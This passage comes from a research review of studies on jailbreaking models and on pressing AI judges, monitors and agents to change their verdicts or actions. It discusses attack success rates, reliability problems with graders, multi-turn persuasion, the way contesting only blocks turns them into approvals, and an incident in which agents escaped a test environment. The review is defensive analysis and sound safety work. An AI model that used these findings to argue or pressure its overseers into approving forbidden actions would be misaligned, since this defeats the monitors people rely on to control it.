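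The largest recent test used repeated attempts at a request rather than one long dialogue. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attackers to put 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models. On the two methods that all three models faced, the newest model, Fable 5.1, had the highest attack success rate at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for the older Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model, which may account for some of its higher rate.

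In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an automated attacker would spend to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the dangerous requests in a field such as biology or hacking. For Grok 4.5, finding a method that worked in every field tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no such method for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. This is compatible with Franco's 2.72% for Fable 5, because a model can occasionally give way even if no single method works reliably.

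### What counts as giving way

Nogueira and colleagues counted an essay as produced if it appeared in any of the target's five replies, even if it carried a disclaimer or the target later softened or retracted it. In at least five of the ten conversations in which Opus pressed another copy of itself on climate change, the target wrote the essay but insisted on a note calling it one-sided, and refused to remove the note when asked. Whether the target's training failed here depends on which harm one is worried about. Anyone who wants to spread the essay can delete the note, so I would not call the refusal intact.

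Language models also judged whether the attempts succeeded. Hagendorff and colleagues scored 100 replies by hand, and their average scores matched those of the three model graders very closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect). But the graders agreed with one another only moderately on the exact score (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which matters because only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. Nogueira and colleagues used a single grader, Qwen3.5-397B, which was also one of the three contestants.

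The choice of grader can greatly change the result. Franco had five models re-grade the same 6,840 apparent successes. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of them as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, so Franco counted only those that at least four of the five models confirmed. Graders can also miss harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the verdicts of three chat models with human verdicts on 596 replies. The models caught between 6% and 65% of the replies that people had judged harmful.

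A grader's errors can even reverse a comparison between targets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the success rate one should expect to measure as

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

where *α* is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two targets that both truly give way half the time. If the grader catches 90% of real successes on the first target and wrongly counts 30% of failures, it will report 60%. If the corresponding figures on the second target are 76% and 16%, it will report 46%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, and the second target looks safer for no reason.

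Repeated attempts can also be mistaken for persuasion. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a target that refuses once may comply on another try. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each with no argument. By their stricter grader, half of the requests succeeded at least once. Llama 2 is an old, small model, and Hagendorff and colleagues set the randomness to zero, so this can't account for their results. Still, multi-turn success rates need to be compared with results from the same number of plain attempts, and few of these studies provide that comparison.

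Because the experimenters told the persuaders to win, the results show what a persuader can do, but not whether a model would try it unasked. The two main studies differ on how much guidance a persuader needs. Hagendorff and colleagues found that simply ordering a model to jailbreak another did not seem to work, and that their persuaders mostly kept to the approaches in their instructions. Nogueira and colleagues gave only a short brief, and Opus came up with arguments that nobody had suggested to it. The difference may be entirely because Opus is the newer model.

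### From chat assistants to overseers

An overseer differs from a chat assistant in its purpose, its output, how much it remembers and whether it has to reply. Some of these differences make the experiments a poor guide to how overseers would respond, but others are less reassuring than they seem.

The pooled success rates don't carry over to AI oversight. The 97% figure is relevant to a person who wants harmful instructions, because that person can try one model after another until one gives way. An agent normally can't choose its overseer, so the rate for a particular pairing matters more to a developer. Those rates ranged from 0% to 65% among the three models that Nogueira and colleagues tested.

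The most important difference between these targets and a monitor is probably the targets' tendency to please. The essays that Opus wrote on the first request look like plain helpfulness, and a monitor has no duty to help the agent it watches. The targets in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues also had almost no instructions, while an overseer has a written policy. Having one seems to help, since Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai than with no standing instructions, both in single messages and in longer conversations. But an overseer may lose some of that protection if it mistakes another model's message for a user's.

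An assistant can also partly comply with a persuader, by adding a disclaimer or watering down an essay, whereas a monitor has to allow an action or block it. This rules out some of the ways in which the targets gave in, but makes any remaining failure worse. An assistant can correct the record by retracting an essay one turn later, but a monitor that withdraws its approval after a deletion has run is too late to prevent it. Counting a success at any turn is therefore the right measure for a monitor, however generous it looks for essays. For a judge that may revise its score until the end of an exchange, the right measure is the result at the last turn.

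Many overseers see each case afresh, which can make them either harder or easier to persuade. In the essay experiment, the rate rose from 6% after one turn to 28% after five, so ending the conversation after the first reply would have prevented most of the essays. But an overseer with no memory of the conversation also doesn't know that it has already refused. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), DeepSeek-Chat tried to make a copy of itself assert a falsehood, and the copy started each of eight attempts with no memory of the others. It gave way at least once on 96% of the subjects. The paper interprets this as a sign that remembering earlier refusals helps a model to keep refusing. That may be true, but an independent one-in-three chance of giving way on each of the eight attempts would also produce 96%.

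Resetting an overseer therefore helps only if something else tracks the number of attempts. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting a bad action approved on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 14% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 64% chance within twenty. A limit on denials, like the one in Claude Code, protects against repeated attempts more than the reset does.

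An overseer that gives no reasons denies the persuader the feedback it needs to adapt its arguments. This would protect some models well. Against Fable 5, Franco's single-attempt persuasion, which used no feedback, succeeded on 0.42% of requests, compared with 5.02% for a method that used the target's replies to search for better wording. Against Fable 5.1, the corresponding figures were 7.63% and 8.75%, so withholding reasons would have helped little. A developer can't assume that withholding reasons will protect an overseer without testing the model it runs on.

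Overseers could also be easier to persuade than assistants, because they may have had no specific training to enforce most of their rules. Developers work hard to train models to refuse dangerous or hateful requests, and the near-zero result on Holocaust denial shows how well a refusal can hold after such training. A rule against deleting shared branches, for example, is usually just written in a policy, and the overseer has to work out from the conversation whether it applies.

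## Experiments in which a judge is pressed to reverse its verdict

Unlike a chat assistant, a judge has no duty to please someone who dislikes its answer. If judges held firm, the jailbreaking results would matter much less for oversight. Several groups have tested whether they do by letting a judge reach a verdict and then arguing against it. Judges often change their verdicts, but the best-known figures are easy to misread, and the evidence that pressure pushes judges away from the truth is more limited than it seems.

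### How Meta pressed nine judges

*Jagged Judges* tested how well judges stick to their verdicts under up to ten turns of pressure. The Meta team used nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges, with items from six existing datasets. Three datasets concern the safety of a chatbot's replies, one concerns toxic language, and one is for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. The sixth contains replies to political questions, and the judges assessed these replies once for hedging and once for refusal to answer. The judges made each of these seven kinds of judgement both as a yes-or-no verdict and on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives 14 tasks of about 100 items each.

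The team recorded each judge's first verdict and then tried to change it. In three checks that applied no pressure, the team repeated the question ten times, added random characters with a note to ignore them, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments.

The team applied six levels of pressure. The first four were scripted: mild doubt, a counterargument, the supposed opinion of an expert, and the supposed agreement of three reviewers. The team measured the effect of each after one challenge and after ten turns. The fifth level mixed these four over ten turns. At the sixth, a persuader model read the conversation so far before writing each new challenge, for up to ten turns. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Reasoning each served as persuader, and the judge saw their messages as coming from an ordinary user.

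Another model, GPT-5, read the judge's replies and recorded the judge's current verdict. A person checked 100 of the transcripts, and the team reports high agreement but gives no figure.

### How many verdicts changed

The meaningless changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Averaged over all nine judges, scripted pressure altered 25% to 71% of verdicts and adaptive pressure 62% to 91%, depending on the task. The scripted range matches only the results for yes-or-no tasks under the strongest script, which cited the supposed agreement of three reviewers. A plain counterargument changed as few as 2% of verdicts on one of the five-point safety tasks.

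The averages by level of pressure give a fuller picture. Each figure is the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's first one:

| Pressure | Yes/no, turn 1 | Yes/no, turn 10 | Five-point, turn 1 | Five-point, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Supposed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Supposed agreement of reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
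| Mixture of the four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The five-point scale protected well against a single challenge from an adaptive persuader but little against ten. This is partly because only changes of at least two points counted, so a judge could move from 4 to 3 without being counted as changed, and then to 2. A yes-or-no judge has no middle position. The Meta team describes yes-or-no verdicts as changing on the first turn or never. That is roughly true of the plain counterargument, but with an adaptive persuader more than two-fifths of the eventual loss came after the first turn.

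The adaptive persuader stood out for how long it kept changing verdicts. Its first message changed about 20% of them, averaged over both scales, which was fewer than the claim that reviewers agreed did. But it was still changing verdicts at the tenth turn, whereas the three mildest scripts changed almost no more after the second and the strongest levelled off at about the fourth.

The judges also differed a great deal:

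| Judge | Reasoned before answering | Changed when the question was repeated | Changed under pressure (average of six levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | Yes | 11.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 6.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | No | 3.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 3.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 1.1% | 48.8% |
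| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | No | 4.6% | 57.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when the team simply repeated the question, yet it reversed nearly half its verdicts under pressure. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least consistent when the question was repeated but the most resistant to pressure. A developer who tests a judge by asking it the same question twice could therefore choose one that is easily pressured into changing its verdicts.

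The three most resistant judges were also the only three that reasoned before answering. The closest comparison is between the two versions of Grok, where the reasoning version changed about half as many verdicts. Both Google models reasoned, so their resistance could equally come from something else in Google's training. The OpenAI and Anthropic judges might have changed fewer verdicts with reasoning switched on, in which case the study overstates how easily a carefully configured judge can be persuaded. The study also tested none of the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

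How often a judge keeps its verdicts on one task poorly predicts how often it keeps them on another. Averaged over the six levels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 83% of its five-point verdicts on one safety dataset but only 12.5% of its yes-or-no verdicts on hedging. GPT-5 kept 3% of its five-point verdicts on whether an AI had written a passage. The kinds of pressure that worked on a judge were much more consistent across datasets than the rates at which it kept its verdicts.

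### Why about half the verdicts survived

The headline range of 62% to 91% doesn't seem to fit the table, where adaptive persuaders had changed only about half the verdicts by turn ten. An appendix gives the reason. Every verdict faced three persuaders in three separate conversations, and the headline counts a verdict as changed if at least one of them succeeded. (Another appendix speaks of averaging the three, which would give lower figures.)

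The results for individual persuaders support this explanation. Averaged over the nine judges, GPT-5.4 changed about 65% of verdicts, Opus 51% and Grok 36%, for an overall average of 51%. If the three had succeeded independently, at least one would have changed the verdict in about 89% of cases (1 − 0.35 × 0.49 × 0.64). The headline measure averages only 73% over the 14 tasks because the persuaders tended to succeed and fail on the same verdicts. The relevant figure is about half for an agent that has one conversation to change a judge's mind, while the headline range fits an agent that can start again with a different persuader.

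The adaptive persuader's first message changed about 20% of verdicts. If every later turn had changed 20% of the remaining verdicts, about 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>) would have survived ten turns. Half survived, because after the first turn the persuader changed only about 5% of the remaining verdicts per turn.

The most likely reason is that some verdicts are much firmer than others. Suppose that half are firm and never change, while each of the rest has a 40% chance of changing on each turn. The first turn then changes 20% of all verdicts, and by the tenth almost all the soft ones have changed, so about half of the original verdicts remain. Because the soft verdicts change first, the number of changes on the first turn is a poor guide to later turns. With only two groups, changes would almost stop after about six turns, but in fact they continued to the end. Some verdicts must therefore be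 of intermediate firmness, and ten turns are too few to show how many of the remaining half would eventually change.

Yes-or-no verdicts divided more sharply than five-point ratings into those that held under pressure and those that were easily reversed. If verdicts had been reversed at a constant rate, 3% of the yes-or-no verdicts would have survived, but 45% did. For five-point ratings, the same calculation gives 34%, and 55% survived, which is closer to a constant rate.

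The difference between firm and soft cases may not be the whole explanation. A judge that has just defended its verdict can see that defence on the next turn, which could make it more likely to keep the verdict. But the items did differ in firmness. The more the nine judges had agreed on an item before any pressure, the less often its verdict changed, with an average rank correlation of −0.59. This agreement predicted changes better than a judge's consistency when asked the same question again, which had a correlation of 0.42 in absolute value. On one safety dataset, verdicts also changed more often when human annotators had disagreed. Claimed agreement among reviewers changed 37.0% of yes-or-no verdicts when the annotators had been split, and 26.6% even when they had been unanimous.

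The Meta team had deliberately chosen borderline items for several of the datasets, which should make judges look less stable than they are. It therefore repeated one yes-or-no safety task with 100 items drawn at random. Scripted pressure changed 12% to 20% of verdicts on these items, 5 to 13 percentage points less than on the borderline items, depending on the level. At least one of the three adaptive persuaders changed the verdict on 70.3% of the random items, compared with 69.7% of the borderline ones. Judges were thus more resistant to scripted pressure on ordinary cases, but not to adaptive pressure. Monitors probably handle mostly ordinary cases, so this may be the study's most important result for oversight, although it comes from one dataset and one scale.

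### Whether pressure leads judges away from the truth

The Meta team concludes that judges usually move away from the right answer when they change their verdicts. On the five datasets with known answers, 56% to 63% of flips under scripted pressure went from a correct verdict to an incorrect one, as did 70% under adaptive pressure. These percentages don't by themselves show that pressure makes judges abandon correct verdicts more readily than incorrect ones, because a judge that starts out mostly right has more correct verdicts to lose.

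If a judge is right on 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions and 20 of its verdicts flip at random, about 15 flips will be corrupting, meaning they turn a correct verdict wrong, and about 5 will correct a wrong one. The corrupting share of random flips on yes-or-no questions, here 75%, therefore equals the judge's starting accuracy. If only 60% of the 20 flips are corrupting, the judge loses 12 of its 75 correct verdicts (16%) and corrects 8 of its 25 wrong ones (32%). Its accuracy still drops from 75% to 71%, but its wrong verdicts were twice as likely to flip as its correct ones.

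The Meta team doesn't report how accurate its judges were at the start, but *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, provides a rough guide. The automated safety judges it compared were right on 72% to 84% of 400 human-labelled replies from one of the collections Meta used. If Meta's judges started in that range, even the 70% under adaptive pressure is lower than random flips would produce, which means wrong verdicts were more likely to flip than right ones. But Meta's borderline items may well have been harder to judge. If its judges started at 60% accuracy, scripted flips would look about random and adaptive flips would be worse than random. The comparison is also imprecise because Meta's figures pool yes-or-no verdicts with five-point ratings, to which the rule doesn't strictly apply.

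More than half of the flips were from a right verdict to a wrong one, so the results support the claim that pressure lowered accuracy overall. They do not show that judges are worse at defending right answers than wrong ones. The persuader was instructed to always argue against the judge's first verdict, so it argued for the wrong answer whenever that verdict was right. A persuader that objected only to verdicts it believed were mistaken could have a very different effect.

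The direction of a flip matters as much for oversight as its accuracy, because a monitor that wrongly blocks a safe action wastes time, while one that wrongly allows a dangerous action may cause harm. The Meta team found that flips on yes-or-no verdicts leaned towards the stricter verdict and flips on five-point ratings towards the more lenient one. Under adaptive pressure, the strict lean came from the political and AI-detection tasks. On the four yes-or-no safety and toxicity tasks, an average of 55% of flips went towards the lenient verdict. This doesn't prove that strict verdicts are easier to overturn, because the persuader always argued against the first verdict, so the result depends on how many verdicts started on each side.

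### Reversing a verdict and steering it

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, report their judges' starting accuracy. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts, and had human preferences for 86 of the pairs. The judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when the question was repeated, and none after a neutral request to reconsider.

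The researchers then challenged each verdict by arguing for the other answer, and the judges reversed 49% of their decisions. Before the challenge, 68% of the verdicts had matched the human preference, so if the judges had reversed verdicts at random, 68% of the reversals would have replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. The actual share was slightly lower, at 64%, because the judges gave up 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. These rates would lower agreement with the human preference from 68% to about 55%.

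In a second version of the experiment, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported the answer the judge had already picked. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but their final verdict matched the answer argued for only 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request. The challenges led judges to change their verdicts but did not, on balance, move them towards the answer being argued for.

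Since the neutral request had changed nothing, these figures imply that about 9 verdicts in 100 moved towards the answer the challenger supported and about 11 moved away from it. The judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge.

This result is strange and fits poorly with the first version, in which an opposing challenge reversed 49% of verdicts. The figures here imply only about 18%. Differences in the wording of the challenges might explain the gap. The experiment used two older judges from one company and only 100 pairs, so the finding of no steering needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

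Even if it holds up, it isn't very reassuring when only one side can object. Suppose that an agent proposes 100 harmful actions, its monitor blocks 80, and the agent contests only the blocks. If the monitor reverses half of them, 60 harmful actions go through instead of 20. The agent only needs to get the monitor to change its verdict, because there are two possible verdicts and reversing a block produces an approval. In 2025, *Persuade Me If You Can* reported that AI agents could get an AI safety monitor to approve actions that went against its policy.

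The ability to steer a judge toward a particular verdict matters when there are more than two possible outcomes, or when the persuader has to argue before it knows the verdict. An agent that wants to be ranked first among ten competitors gains little by unsettling the judge's first choice, since one of the other eight could take the top place. An agent that submits its argument with its work can't save it for unfavourable verdicts, so it risks unsettling a favourable one. A judge that can be unsettled but not steered is therefore much safer in these settings than in an appeals process open only to the loser.

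Dutta and Moharir also found that a reversal may not last. In a smaller test, they challenged 59 decisions three times in a row. After the first challenge, 10.2% of the decisions differed from the original verdict. This rose to 39.0% after the second challenge and fell to 18.6% after the third. In total, 27 of the 59 decisions (46%) changed at some point. *Jagged Judges* mainly reports the judge's position at the last turn, so it could miss temporary reversals, even though an agent needs only a temporary approval from a monitor.

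The judges' stated confidence did not help identify the verdicts that would later flip. It was between 70 and 100 out of 100 for every decision. Disagreement between the two judges was more informative, as they reversed 75% of their decisions on pairs where they had first disagreed and 43% where they had agreed. The Meta study found a similar link between agreement and firmness.

### The same argument from a user or side by side

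In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much the way a counterargument is presented affects a model's verdict. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects including medicine, logic and common sense. For each model, they collected questions that another model had answered differently and used the other model's full reasoning as the counterargument. In one condition, the user sent the counterargument as a follow-up. In the other, the model saw its original answer and the counterargument together in a fresh comparison and chose the more accurate one.

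The models adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time when a user presented it in conversation and 43.6% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. Seven of the eight models switched more often in conversation. Llama 4 Scout switched 77.9% of the time in conversation and 53.4% side by side, and GPT-4.1 switched 36.2% and 26.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, at 37.6% in conversation and 46.1% side by side. The reasoning was identical in both conditions, so the conversational format itself made most models more likely to switch. A short, confident assertion with no reasons changed the models' answers 84.5% of the time, so length and detail didn't account for all of a rebuttal's success.

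When a user presented the full counterargument, these models gave up 66.4% of their wrong answers and 45.2% of their right ones. Kim and Khashabi had selected the questions so that roughly half of the first answers were right, so about half of random flips would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The actual share works out to about 39%. Pressure therefore raised accuracy in this experiment. It lowered accuracy in Dutta and Moharir's, although the judges there also gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Much of the difference comes from the judges' initial accuracy, because a sample with more wrong answers leaves more for a challenge to correct.

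The side-by-side comparison was better for accuracy as well as stability. Kim and Khashabi took the share of wrong answers that a model gave up and subtracted the share of right answers that it gave up. The difference was 24.6 percentage points for the side-by-side comparison, 21.1 for the full rebuttal from a user and 17.1 for the confident assertion. In this experiment, a judge could be made more resistant to pressure without losing its ability to recognise a mistake. All the questions had one correct option, so the result may not hold for open-ended judgements.

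### Legal decisions with no agreed answer

Many questions put to judges have no agreed answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had split the human judges. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups (ten pairs of related models or settings) decided the cases. Suttle and Lillis argue that a good legal judge must be open to persuasion without letting the advocates' relative skill decide the outcome.

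In one part of the study, the judge first decided a case from the facts alone and then faced an argument for the other side. Suttle and Lillis presented that argument in two ways. Either the judge saw the case afresh with the argument attached, or it saw its own earlier decision followed by the argument from a user. They expected the second version to make judges hold on to their decisions. The shares that changed were:

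| Judge | Argument alone | Own decision shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, less reasoning | 18% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 44% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, less reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 74% | 46% |
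| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 93% | 69% |

The four Claude set-ups did the opposite of what Suttle and Lillis had expected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly rejected the argument when it came with the case, but mostly accepted the same argument when a user offered it as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the change to sycophancy. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model did keep their earlier decisions somewhat more when they could see them. Whether a judge should see its previous verdict before hearing an appeal therefore depends on the model. This qualifies Kim and Khashabi's finding that most models yield more easily in conversation, though the two comparisons differ because Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition also showed the model its first answer.

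More reasoning did not clearly protect judges in this part of the study, though the Meta results might suggest it would. Judges with more reasoning changed their decisions less often in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the differences were small.

In the main experiment, each judge received arguments from both sides. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy would have let each advocate win half the time. All 20 set-ups favoured some advocates over others. In the most lopsided pairing for each judge, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. Since these cases have no agreed answer, a judge may be right to be swayed by the better argument.

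Sensitivity to the order of the arguments is harder to excuse. Suttle and Lillis reran the cases argued by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the two sides swapped. The winner changed in 11% of trials judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% of those judged by GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, because even with no arguments the judges returned their most common decision only 71% to 97% of the time. But for almost every judge, swapping the order changed more decisions than that inconsistency could explain.

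GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning also shows that a low persuadability score can be misleading. With two advocates, it looked like the least persuadable judge because the advocates' skill made little difference to its decisions. When it heard only one side, it changed its decision about 80% of the time. It apparently could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker one, so its decisions between two advocates were partly random. A developer who measured only how often the better advocate won could mistake this randomness for independent judgement.

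To see whether the judges were responding to legal substance, Suttle and Lillis had two advocate models argue against copies of themselves, where only one copy had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with success rates from 51% to 68%, so content seems to have had some influence on the judges. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, while the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may therefore reward qualities that a trained lawyer would not, although the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance.

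## Experiments in which advisers and peers sway a working agent

Agents that work in a team rely on their teammates' messages and code. If a coding agent takes a forbidden shortcut after hearing from a teammate, it may have accepted the teammate's reasons (*argument*), given way because the teammate seemed senior or several teammates agreed (*deference*), or seen that somebody had already taken the shortcut and got away with it (*precedent*). The behaviour looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, removing persuasive prose from messages would not remove a bad example from the shared code.

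### Good and bad advice on three tasks

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how far an adviser can sway an agent that can do the job alone. One reason they give for the work is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Their six agents ran on Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

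In the web task, the agent followed links between copies of real sites to find a safe download of a video game, and some of the sites carried viruses. In the shopping task, it looked for the best deal among real listings that included a scam. In the coding task, it chose one of four proposed code changes, only one of which fixed a security flaw without adding another. It could read the code but not run it.

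GPT-5 played the adviser throughout. It knew the right answer and wrote a new message at each decision. The agent saw this message as a suggestion from an outside adviser and could not reply. A helpful adviser recommended the best action, while a malicious one tried to steer the agent away from it or towards the worst. The shopping and coding tasks each involved a single decision, so only the web task tested advice over several steps.

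| Task | Number of tasks | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online purchases | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing a code change | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice cut the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. The figures for individual models are rough because there were so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on web navigation, a difference of three tasks, but only 10 points on code changes. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because every model did worse under malicious advice on every kind of task.

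An agent can also follow bad advice while making little use of good advice. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 41.7 points on average, while helpful advice raised it by only 3.3, even though the adviser knew the answer.

### Agents that could tell the advice was bad

In a later version, Robinson and colleagues asked each agent to rate the advised action from −1 (entirely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The agents rated malicious advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice +0.54, and all six models distinguished between the two. The agents could therefore judge that the malicious advice worked against their goal, but they had often followed it.

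Robinson and colleagues blame naive trust, which they suspect comes from training on human preferences. But the ratings show what an agent could work out when asked, and nobody asked in the original runs. The agents may not have checked, like the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

A second test suggests that trust is only part of the explanation. The researchers warned the agent in its instructions that the suggestion might be manipulative. This raised success under malicious advice by at least 25 points on web navigation and purchases, but by only 0.8 points on code changes. A suspicious agent still has to find the flaw in the code, and the adviser's account of that code may make the flaw harder to see.

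### A remedy that tracks trust in the adviser

The proposed remedy is a *harness*, software around the model that controls what it reads and does. It keeps the adviser's words away from the model's own reasoning and maintains a number, *λ*, for how far to trust the adviser. Trust starts at 0.5, and each piece of advice goes through five steps:

1. The model reads the advice only to extract the action it recommends.
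2. In a separate context, without the adviser's words, the model rates that action *v*, from −1 to 1.
3. The harness treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood of that rating if the adviser is helpful, and (1 − *v*)/2 if it is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives *P*, the new probability that the adviser is helpful, and trust moves part of the way towards it.
4. In a third context, the model chooses its own action with no advice at all.
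5. If the two actions differ, the harness compares trust with *τ*, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone, and takes the adviser's action only if trust is higher.

The formulas for step 3 are:

*P* = (1 + *v*)*λ* / [(1 + *v*)*λ* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *λ*)]

new *λ* = *λ* + 0.5 × |*v*| × (*P* − *λ*)

If the model rates the first piece of advice −0.5, *P* is 0.25 and trust falls to about 0.44, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone would keep its own choice. If the model rates the advice +0.9, trust rises to 0.7025, just enough for the same agent to follow it.

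| Set-up | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the instructions | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 points, twice as much as the warning did. It also added 22.5 points on code changes. Under helpful advice, it lowered success by 17.2 points, leaving only 2.7 of the 19.9 points gained from having an adviser, although Robinson and colleagues write that the harness largely retains that benefit. If good and bad advisers were equally common, an agent that never read its messages would do about as well (71.2%) as one with the harness (70.4%).

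After one piece of advice with a positive rating *v*, trust is 0.5 + 0.25*v*<sup>2</sup>, so an agent that succeeds 67% of the time alone will accept only advice that it rates above about 0.82. If the threshold *τ* is set to 0.5 instead, the harness accepts any advice rated above zero. On code changes, agents with this setting succeeded 55% of the time under malicious advice and 100% under helpful advice, an average of 77.5%, compared with 66.7% for unadvised agents. The harness can therefore do better than ignoring the adviser, at least on tasks with a single decision.

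The harness failed on the web task, where every setting left agents below their unadvised success rate. The models rated even good next steps close to zero on that task, which gave the harness little useful information. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the researchers tested separately, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the plain warning worked better than the harness.

Another weakness is that, in a long exchange, the harness can follow advice that the model has just rated harmful. Its last step compares the agent's record with the adviser's and doesn't use the model's rating of the current action. After three pieces of advice rated +0.9, trust is about 0.90, and a fourth rated −0.5 lowers it only to 0.86, so the harness would still follow the fourth. The experiments couldn't reveal this because each adviser was either helpful or malicious throughout.

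### Peers from the same group and from another

Robinson's adviser gave reasons, but other researchers leave them out and vary only who gives the answer, as the psychologist Solomon Asch did in the 1950s. Asch's participants heard several actors give the same wrong answer before saying which line matched another in length, and they went along with the actors on about 32% of those trials.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, put 12 open models through a similar test with nine sets of questions, from line lengths to logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, then saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer. Models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another.

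The experiment grouped models and their peers as AI or human, as the model's family or GPT, or by meaningless blue and green labels. The colour labels had the largest effect, cutting conformity to the other group to 4.2%. Models did not significantly discount peers described as human. Resisting the other group did not make models better judges. The majority was always wrong in this experiment, so a model that ignored outsiders for no good reason would still appear to have good judgement.

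A lone dissenter cut conformity among Asch's participants from about 32% to 5.5%. But among the models, a peer that gave the right answer made no difference if it came from the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, conformity rose to 21.4%. In a team of models from several companies, a correct objection from an outsider might therefore strengthen a wrong consensus.

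These effects were strongest when models answered without reasoning first. When models did reason first, conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the group effects became too small to distinguish from chance. Most current agents reason before acting, so the group effects probably matter more for the cheaper, faster models that developers use for routine checks.

Soffer and colleagues found that an unverified credential influenced models more than group membership did. Models adopted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time when told that their peers were safety-aligned, and 6.2% of the time when told that the peers were not.

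### Bosses and subordinates

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) used rank as the label. Six models played pairs such as a school principal and a teacher in conversations of up to 15 turns. In some conversations, one character tried to change the other's opinion, and in others, one made a request that a model should refuse. Science News covered the work in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026).

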